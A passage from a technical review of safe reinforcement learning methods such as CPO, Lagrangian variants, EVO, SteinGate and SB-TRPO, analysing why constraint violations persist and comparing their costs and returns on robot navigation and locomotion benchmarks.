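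The theory can use total cost instead of discounted cost, but the guarantee is weaker. Chemingui and colleagues use a version of CPO's inequality for episodes of H steps, which bounds the surrogate's error by 2H²ε times the average total variation between the old and new policies. Here ε is again the largest expected cost advantage in any state. For 1,000 steps and an average KL divergence of 0.01, the bound is about 141,000ε, a hundred times the bound for discounted cost at γ = 0.99.

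### Errors that repeat at every update

One possible explanation for the 2019 results was that CPO repeats its surrogate error at every update, while a learned multiplier builds up a correction. A simplified model makes this precise. Let e_k be the excess over the limit after update k. If each CPO update aims exactly at the limit, but the true cost always turns out b higher than predicted, then

e_{k+1} = b.

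The excess stays at b however long training lasts.

A Lagrangian method uses the rule λ_{k+1} = λ_k + ηe_k while λ is above zero. Adding up this rule over K updates gives

average excess = (λ_K − λ_0)/(ηK).

If λ rises from 0 to 5 over 500 updates with η = 0.035, the average excess is 5/(500 × 0.035) ≈ 0.29, or at most that if λ reaches zero along the way. The benefit of integral control is that this formula comes from the update rule alone, so it holds however wrong the surrogate is, provided that λ settles down. The formula applies to the plain update, whereas the SafePO settings that Wagner and colleagues list use the Adam optimizer, which rescales each change in λ.

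The noisy-gradient example shows where b might come from. The table assumes fresh noise of the same strength at every update. The true cost gradient has length 50.

| Length of the noise | True rise in cost after one update at the limit | Excess at which CPO settles | Largest reduction CPO predicts for one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.1 |
| 25 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 7.9 |
| 50 | 3.4 | 5.7 | 10.0 |
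| 100 | 4.8 | 13.2 | 15.8 |

With the same noise, TRPO-Lagrangian can settle only at λ = 0.8 and an excess of zero.

The model is a hypothesis about CPO's failures, and it can't explain a steady excess larger than the reduction CPO predicts it can make in one update. With an excess that large, CPO would switch to recovery updates, which ignore reward. The average excess of 45 with OpenAI's code seems too large for the model to explain, and CPO's high returns there would be surprising if most of its updates had been recovery updates.

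Noise is a possible explanation, because it also inflates the predicted reduction. In the last row of the table, CPO is 13.2 over the limit and its largest predicted reduction is 15.8, so it takes no recovery steps and continues to optimize reward. No step in the trust region can actually reduce the violation by more than 7.1. Nobody has measured whether the noise in Safety Gym was strong enough to have this effect.

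The model is unsuitable when the constraint limit is zero. Wagner and colleagues measured the angle between each update and the reward gradient on CarCircle. For CPO and C-TRPO, most angles were around 90° or more, which indicates that both algorithms spent much of their time in recovery. For SB-TRPO, most angles were between 60° and 70°.

The size of the trust region also affects violations. In the example, the steady excess is proportional to √δ, so reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.001 would cut it by a factor of about three. This agrees with Gronauer's experiments, in which CPO had a small trust region and usually met the limit, although his tuning for each task could also explain that result.

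Tangri and Calliess report evidence both for and against the model. They ran CPO with the requirement that at most 2% of episodes be too costly, using 30 seeds on each of three tasks. Over the second half of training, the average share of too-costly episodes was 3.0%, 6.0% and 4.1%. On the task with 3.0%, a simulated ant with a limited battery, the share varied by only about 0.4 percentage points, so CPO had settled above its target rather than oscillating around it. But CPPO, a Lagrangian method built on PPO, also ended above 2% on all three tasks, at 4.8%, 4.5% and 35.4%. On the icy grid, where the share was 35.4%, CPPO earned as much reward as unconstrained PPO, so its penalty can have had little effect. A learned multiplier removes the excess only if it rises far enough before training ends.

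A direct test would compare CPO's predicted cost at each update with the cost measured in the next batch. If the model is right, the measured cost should be higher on average, by about as much as the excess. Larger batches would help identify the source. Four times as much data halves the noise, which cuts the excess in the table from 13.2 to 5.7, but more data would not reduce the costs that even an exact surrogate misses. Another test would lower CPO's target a little after each update that ends over the limit and raise it after each one that ends under. If nothing else changed and the average cost moved to the limit, the missing correction would be the likely cause.

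### Margins for costly episodes

A method called EVO comes close to that last experiment, though its purpose is different. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, aim to reduce the number of very costly episodes. EVO adds a margin to CPO's constraint:

surrogate cost + margin ≤ d.

EVO bases the margin on how far the costlier episodes exceed the average cost. Extreme value theory shows that the amounts by which samples exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. EVO fits this distribution to these excesses and uses one of its quantiles as the margin. Suppose the fitted distribution has a scale of 10 and a shape of 0.1, and the algorithm uses the median. The margin is then 7.2, so with a cost limit of 25, the surrogate cost must be at most 17.8. EVO also reuses episodes from older policies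 to fit the distribution, and it replays samples with extreme rewards or costs more often.

During training, EVO raises the quantile in proportion to the excess when the average cost is over the limit, and lowers it when the average cost is under. EVO is therefore a version of CPO with an accumulating correction, and in the experiments it stayed within the limit where CPO did not. The replay and the fitted margin could also have caused the improvement, so this is only suggestive evidence for the feedback model.

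The same rule weakens the claim that EVO controls costly episodes. While the average cost stays below the limit, the quantile keeps falling until the margin disappears, so in the long run the rule steers the average towards the limit and doesn't control the tail. Gao and colleagues prove that the expected cost never exceeds the limit if the margin is as large as CPO's worst-case error. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, such a margin could equal the entire limit of 25 once ε reached about 0.018.

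Gao and colleagues tested EVO, their own method, against simple baselines on eight tasks, with six seeds and a cost limit of 25. They report that EVO's average cost soon fell below the limit and stayed there, with returns similar to CPO's on the navigation tasks. PPO-Lagrangian's cost oscillated strongly, and both PPO-Lagrangian and RCPO frequently exceeded the limit.

### A gate between reward and cost

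SteinGate, also built on CPO, checks the whole distribution of episode costs before each update. It divides each episode's cost by the limit and caps the result at 1, so all episodes over the limit count equally. It then compares the batch with a reference distribution that the designer considers safe. The comparison adds three penalties: one for too few episodes with no cost, one for too many over the limit, and one for a mismatch among the rest. The last penalty uses the kernelized Stein discrepancy, which measures how far a set of samples is from a known distribution without estimating the samples' density.

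If the reference risk plus the penalties is at most 0.10, SteinGate takes a step to increase reward. Otherwise it takes a step that only lowers cost. For example, if 2 of 16 episodes exceed the limit and the reference allows none, the penalty for these episodes alone is 0.125, so the next step only lowers cost. CRPO similarly switches between reward and cost, but based only on the average cost.

Chemingui and colleagues prove that an update keeps the risk within its budget if the penalty is large enough to cover the surrogate's worst-case error. In their experiments, they fixed the penalty weights at 1.0 and 0.1, so the theorem doesn't apply to the reported runs.

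The table compares SteinGate with CPO, EVO and Simmer, a variant of Sauté RL that changes the cost budget gradually during training. It gives the share of episodes within the limit of 25 during the last fifth of training, with the average return of those episodes in parentheses.

| Task | CPO | EVO | Simmer | SteinGate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 25.8% (19.2) | 98.8% (3.7) | 85.8% (12.3) | 98.7% (9.8) |
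| PointCircle | 77.5% (47.2) | 99.0% (44.3) | 91.5% (40.8) | 99.2% (46.2) |
| CarGoal | 25.7% (22.9) | 99.7% (3.2) | 69.8% (15.6) | 99.8% (12.7) |
| CarCircle | 57.8% (18.2) | 99.5% (15.6) | 97.7% (14.5) | 99.7% (16.8) |

The returns overstate CPO's performance because they exclude its unsafe episodes. If those episodes count as zero, CPO's return on PointGoal falls to 5.0, compared with 9.6 for SteinGate and 10.6 for Simmer. SteinGate has the highest return on the other three tasks by this measure.

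Chemingui and colleagues reproduced EVO's safety but not its returns. Gao and colleagues had reported returns similar to CPO's, but in Chemingui and colleagues' tests EVO's returns were about a fifth of CPO's on PointGoal and a seventh on CarGoal. Chemingui and colleagues had to choose several undocumented settings for EVO after a limited search, so the low returns may reflect their choices.

Variation in episode cost around an acceptable average can't fully explain why so few of CPO's episodes stayed within the limit on the Goal tasks. A share of 26%, well below half, suggests that the average itself was too high, and Chemingui and colleagues describe sustained violations by CPO, particularly on CarGoal.

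In additional runs, the average cost of PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian also stayed above the limit for sustained periods. The feedback model predicts that such an excess shrinks as λ rises, so either λ rose too slowly for runs of 10 million steps, or the policies could not respond to it. In OmniSafe's own navigation results, both methods were likewise over the limit on average. Chemingui and colleagues used OmniSafe's baselines with default settings and did not tune them for individual tasks. SteinGate's target was much lower than 25, since its default reference distribution for episodes with costs between zero and the limit has an average cost of about 7. A Lagrangian baseline with a lower target would have shown how much of the difference between the methods came from the target.

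### When any unsafe step is a failure

Wagner and colleagues set the limit to zero for ten baselines from SafePO and trained each for 20 million steps with five seeds. They used the hardest versions of the navigation tasks, which have the most hazards. The table gives the share of episodes with no unsafe steps, with the average return of all episodes in parentheses.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | SB-TRPO |
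|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 86% (8.7) | 81% (13) | 99% (0.96) | 99% (7.5) |
| PointPush | 59% (−0.47) | 78% (−0.65) | 77% (−1.6) | 79% (0.43) |
| CarPush | 65% (−0.20) | 89% (−0.21) | 93% (−1.4) | 71% (0.53) |
| PointGoal | 47% (2.8) | 79% (0.11) | 86% (−1.5) | 68% (2.4) |
| CarGoal | 45% (2.6) | 75% (0.29) | 82% (−0.89) | 66% (2.1) |
| Hopper | 58% (890) | 60% (160) | 100% (880) | 100% (860) |
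| Swimmer | 57% (40) | 33% (21) | 99% (−3.8) | 98% (49) |

PPO-Lagrangian was unsafe in more than half of its episodes on both Goal tasks, with average costs of 42 and 54, and its returns on both Push tasks were negative. On Hopper and Swimmer, its safety varied so much between seeds that some runs must have been nearly always safe and others nearly always unsafe. Wagner and colleagues blame the update rule for λ, because λ can only rise when the cost limit is zero and so depends heavily on its starting value. They used SafePO's default starting value of 0.001 without trying others, but for SB-TRPO they searched β between 0.6 and 0.9 and then used 0.75 on every task.

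Wagner and colleagues, who had no stake in either algorithm, found that CPO had a lower average cost than TRPO-Lagrangian on all seven tasks. This reverses the 2019 result and contradicts GUARD, where TRPO-Lagrangian usually had the lower cost under the same limit of zero. But CPO kept its cost low mostly by doing very little. Its return was negative on five tasks, and TRPO-Lagrangian had a higher return on six of the seven.

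CPO can get stuck. Suppose a robot earns a reward for entering a room, where it might take an unsafe action. The best policy always enters and never takes that action. But while there is any chance of the unsafe action, entering more often raises the expected cost, so CPO's recovery steps never make the robot more likely to enter. If it entered half the time at the start of training, it will enter at most half the time at the end. SB-TRPO avoids this because it doesn't have to use the whole trust region to lower cost. Wagner and colleagues prove that SB-TRPO converges to the best of the policies with the lowest possible cost, given exact updates, finite states and actions, and β below 1.

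With the baselines' limit raised from 0 to 15, CPO's share of safe episodes on CarCircle fell from 99% to 54%, while its return from safe episodes rose from 0.96 to 8.3. On Swimmer, CPO's share of safe episodes fell from 99% to 0.1%, and TRPO-Lagrangian's fell from 33% to zero. A limit of 15 on the average permits some unsafe steps in every episode, and on Swimmer nearly every episode had some.

SB-TRPO offered the best balance on most tasks, but about a third of its episodes on the Goal tasks still included an unsafe step. In those tasks, the robot incurs a cost only if it touches a hazard, so most updates contain little information about near misses. Wagner and colleagues attribute some of the remaining unsafe behavior to sparse costs and noisy gradients, which affect every algorithm they tested, and they recommend adding separate safeguards when deploying a trained policy.
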